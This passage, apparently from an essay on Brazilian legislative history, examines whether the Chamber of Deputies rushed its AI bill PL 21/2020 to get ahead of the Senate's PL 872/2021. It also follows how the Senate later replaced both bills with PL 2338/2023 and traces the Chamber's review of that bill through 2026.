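After seventeen months with little movement, the Chamber took PL 21/2020 from the urgency vote to final approval in twelve weeks. Aides to the Digital Front told Silva and colleagues that the Chamber sped up to get ahead of a rival Senate bill, PL 872/2021. If the aides were right, the deputies also wanted a procedural advantage.

### The advantage of going first

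The chamber where a bill starts decides on the other chamber's changes, so it has the final say when they disagree. If the Senate had amended PL 21/2020 to make companies strictly liable for harm from their AI systems, the Chamber could have rejected the amendment and restored Canziani's rule, under which most victims had to prove fault. The Senate could have prevented this only by rejecting the whole bill or by not voting on it.

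Silva and colleagues explain that Congress can also join bills on the same subject to the one that has advanced furthest. The legislators behind the other bills then have to work by amending someone else's text.

The two houses had already competed like this over data protection. The Chamber passed its bill in May 2018, and the Senate approved it that July instead of a Senate bill. Deputies who remembered this had good reason to think going first would work again.

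### The national strategy and the European proposal

The federal government published its national AI strategy in April 2021, after a public consultation that drew more than a thousand contributions. The strategy has nine themes and 73 actions. At a Senate debate on 16 July, Henrique de Oliveira Miguel, an official at the science ministry, said that a legal framework was essential to the strategy and that the government would revise the strategy once the framework was in place (Senado Federal, *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos*, 2021).

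This gave Congress an official reason to pass a law, but little guidance on what to put in it. Silva and colleagues considered the strategy shallow. Dora Kaufman, who studies the social effects of AI at the Catholic University of São Paulo, pointed out in the Senate debate that the strategy had no funding.

The European Commission published its proposal for an AI Act in the same month. Kaufman said it was apparently the only bill of its kind in the world. The Commission had spent three years on the 108-page proposal, and she expected Europeans to debate it for at least another three. She took this as a reason for Brazil not to rush.

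The two events might help explain why the Senate took up its rival bill, PL 872, in May, but not why the bill existed, because Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo had already introduced it on 12 March.

### What PL 872/2021 proposed

Vital do Rêgo's *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021* had six short articles, one of which only set its effective date. He wanted to bring international ethical principles into Brazilian law, mainly those of the OECD and the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 University of Montreal statement on responsible AI. The bill did not define AI, name a regulator, set penalties or assign liability for damage.

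Article 4 was the most demanding part. It required AI "solutions" to respect people's autonomy, not restrict their lifestyle choices, be open to democratic scrutiny and include safety tools that allowed a human to intervene. Decisions made by AI had to be traceable and free of discriminatory bias. Article 5 gave guidelines to public authorities, including tax incentives for companies that invested in research and a guarantee that the country would adopt AI gradually.

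Silva and colleagues describe the bill as restrictive, which is only partly true. It gave individuals no right to an explanation, so the woman who was refused a loan would have had less to rely on than under Bismarck's text. But it was stricter on bias than Canziani's substitute, which only recommended that companies try to reduce it. Kaufman told senators that developers could mitigate bias but not eliminate it with current techniques. Read literally, the bill would therefore have put many companies in breach of the law however careful they were.

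### The Senate's attempt to vote in May

PL 872 moved quickly at first. On 25 May 2021 the Senate put it on the next day's plenary agenda and named Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, according to the Senate's record of the bill. No committee had examined it, since the Senate was sending bills straight to the plenary during the pandemic.

By two o'clock on 26 May, senators had filed seventeen amendments, which went far beyond the original principles to cover jobs, false news, hate speech, disability and civil liability. The Senate took the bill off the agenda the same day and agreed on 27 May to hold a debate on it. The debate took place on 16 July, ten days after the Chamber voted for urgency on PL 21/2020.

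### Why business groups objected

Much of the opposition from business was to the amendments. Senator Styvenson Valentim, whose own 2019 bill would have made human supervisors liable for AI systems, proposed a similar amendment. According to Silva and colleagues, Rafael Krug, a director of the IT companies' federation Fenainfo, said the amendment's wording would make a number of future advances impossible.

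Loren Spíndola of ABES, the software association, told senators that if a person had to confirm every decision, somebody would have to approve each email before a spam filter could move it, and a pacemaker would have to wait for a doctor before responding to a heart attack. These are good arguments against universal human supervision, but the original text of PL 872 asked only for human intervention "whenever necessary" and for tools that made it possible.

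Spíndola also objected to the guarantee of gradual adoption, which she said would slow technologies already mature and reliable. Article 5 set that guideline for governments, not companies, though a government could have used it to justify restrictions.

The economy ministry had similar doubts. Its representative, Jackline Conca, thought terms such as "autonomy" and "traceable decisions" were too vague and would create legal uncertainty. She asked whether it made sense to demand democratic scrutiny of an algorithm that controls sensors in a factory. Sergio Paulo Gallindo of Brasscom, an association of technology companies, wanted a law that mainly funded AI adoption and training. He said public investment in AI was only 1.3 per cent of private investment.

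Kaufman, by contrast, criticised PL 872 for setting no fines and not saying who would check compliance. The same criticism applies to PL 21/2020, so it is not a reason to prefer the Chamber's bill.

### Did the Chamber hurry to beat the Senate?

According to Silva and colleagues, the aides said the Chamber accelerated PL 21/2020 so that the Senate would not pass PL 872 first and make it the lead bill. The researchers do not name the aides, quote them directly or say how many there were. Because the aides worked for the Front, they were well placed to know why its members wanted urgency, but they may also have liked the idea that it had outmanoeuvred the Senate.

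The dates give the story some support. The Chamber voted for urgency six weeks after PL 872 nearly reached a vote. Senators had shown that they could take an AI bill to the plenary with one day's notice, and they could try again. Senator Eduardo Girão, who chaired the July debate, suggested that the Senate might decide on the bill in the second half of the year.

PL 872 had stalled by the time the Chamber acted. The Senate had withdrawn it, the amendments would have changed it in several different ways, and senators had agreed to more debate. When Kaufman objected to a vote in the second half of the year, Girão apologised and said that many more debates would be needed. The Senado Federal record has no further entry for the bill until 13 October, when the Chamber had already passed PL 21/2020 and a senator asked for the science committee to examine PL 872.

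A race with the Senate is therefore a better explanation for the urgency vote in July than for the rush in September, when the Senate showed no sign of voting on PL 872.

Canziani gave different reasons. She told the July hearing that urgency would bring the discussion to the plenary and give it prominence, and she told deputies in September that delay would discourage investment. She did not mention the Senate in either statement, but this is weak evidence against the aides' account, since a rapporteur would be unlikely to announce that she was trying to act before the Senate. Her first reason is also compatible with theirs. The bill had been in committee since February 2020 and needed a push, and a rival bill would have been a good occasion to give it one.

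Companies wanted legal certainty, meaning rules clear and stable enough to show in advance what the law allowed. Silva and colleagues consider this the main concern behind Canziani's text. Spíndola told the Chamber's hearing on 8 July that a framework would provide legal certainty, and told the Senate eight days later that compulsory human supervision would remove it. Supporting PL 21/2020 and resisting parts of the Senate's bill both served ABES's aim of securing that certainty. Companies had reason to want PL 21/2020 to move first, even if they did not care which house got the credit.

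Unlike some other industry bodies, Fenainfo opposed any regulation. Its representative, Sebben, warned in slides for the 8 July hearing that banning AI from operating without human involvement would make Brazil the only country unable to run self-driving cars. Bismarck's bill contained no such ban, so Sebben may have been thinking of Valentim's proposals in the Senate.

Urgency votes were also common. Arthur Lira, who became president of the Chamber in February 2021, used them heavily, and on 6 July the deputies dealt with three other urgency requests after the one on AI. The Chamber hardly needed a special motive to put a bill under urgency. The national strategy, the European proposal, PL 872 and Gustavo Fruet's stricter bill in the Chamber all appeared between March and May and could each help explain why it chose this bill in July, but the timing does not show which of them mattered most.

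PL 872 probably helped trigger the urgency vote, but it is much less likely to have been the only reason. Without the aides' accounts, there would be little reason to single it out from the other events of that spring.

### The Senate puts PL 21/2020 aside

At least some of the bill's supporters wanted it finished quickly, although Silva and colleagues suggested that supporters might be in no hurry if the Chamber's real aim was to secure the final word. On 25 November 2021, the parliamentary front for entrepreneurship, a separate group from the Digital Front, wrote to the Senate asking it to start work on PL 21/2020 and approve it. The letter appears in the Senate's official history of the bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*.

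The Senate did not begin work on PL 21/2020 until 3 February 2022. It then joined the bill to PL 872 and Valentim's PL 5051/2019, but did not vote on any of them. Instead, Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco set up a commission of jurists to draft a new text to replace all three, according to the commission's minutes (Senado Federal, 2022). Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. According to Palhares (2022), a data protection lawyer, the commission had 120 days to deliver a bill. Its final report, which fills more than 900 pages of the Senate's official journal, was added to the legislative file on 8 December 2022.

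In September 2021, ABES asked the Chamber to approve Canziani's substitute the day after she presented it. In February 2023, ABES and another organisation asked the Senate not to vote on the jurists' text without a broad public consultation. The jurists' text was longer and stricter, so it did need more scrutiny, but the contrast suggests that ABES judged how much consultation was enough partly by what the bill contained.

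Pacheco introduced the jurists' draft as PL 2338/2023. In August 2023 the Senate joined PL 21/2020 and the other AI bills to it and sent them all to a temporary committee, with Gomes again as rapporteur. The committee held hearings between October 2023 and September 2024, with guests from Google, banks, universities and the data protection authority, as well as the singer Marisa Monte.

The committee approved its text on 5 December 2024, and the Senate passed it on 10 December. Like the Chamber in 2021, the Senate used an urgency procedure for the final vote. But its committee had worked on the bills for almost sixteen months by then, and Gomes had published several versions of his report since June. Critics therefore had far more time to study the wording than they had in the Chamber.

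The Senate's bill sorts AI systems by risk, based on their effects on people's lives and fundamental rights, and sets different rules for each level, Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. It also provides for fines, which PL 21/2020 never did. Its copyright rule is nearly the opposite of Canziani's exception, because it would make companies pay rights holders for works they use to train commercial systems.

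Once PL 2338 had passed, the Senate declared PL 21/2020 moot and archived it. PL 872 went to the archive in the same decision.

If the Chamber hurried to secure the final word on AI, it failed, though the aides may still be right about the motive. Going first gave the Chamber less of an advantage than the data protection precedent suggested, because it could not make the Senate vote on its bill, and the Senate was free to write and pass another. It is also unclear whether PL 21/2020 stopped PL 872, which had stalled months before the Chamber's bill arrived.

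### The Chamber as revising chamber

PL 2338 began in the Senate, so the two houses' roles are now reversed. The Chamber can amend the bill, but the Senate will decide whether to keep the changes.

The Chamber set up a special committee to examine it. Canziani, who had moved to the PSD, became the committee's chair in May 2025, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the PP as rapporteur, the role she had held in 2021.

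Progress has been slow. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote because Ribeiro's report was unfinished, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. He also said the bill could advance only after talks with the Senate, as Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). Such talks make sense because the Chamber is the revising house, and senators could reject any changes they had not agreed to beforehand.

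By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) described the bill as one of his priorities during the campaign. On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias's *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).
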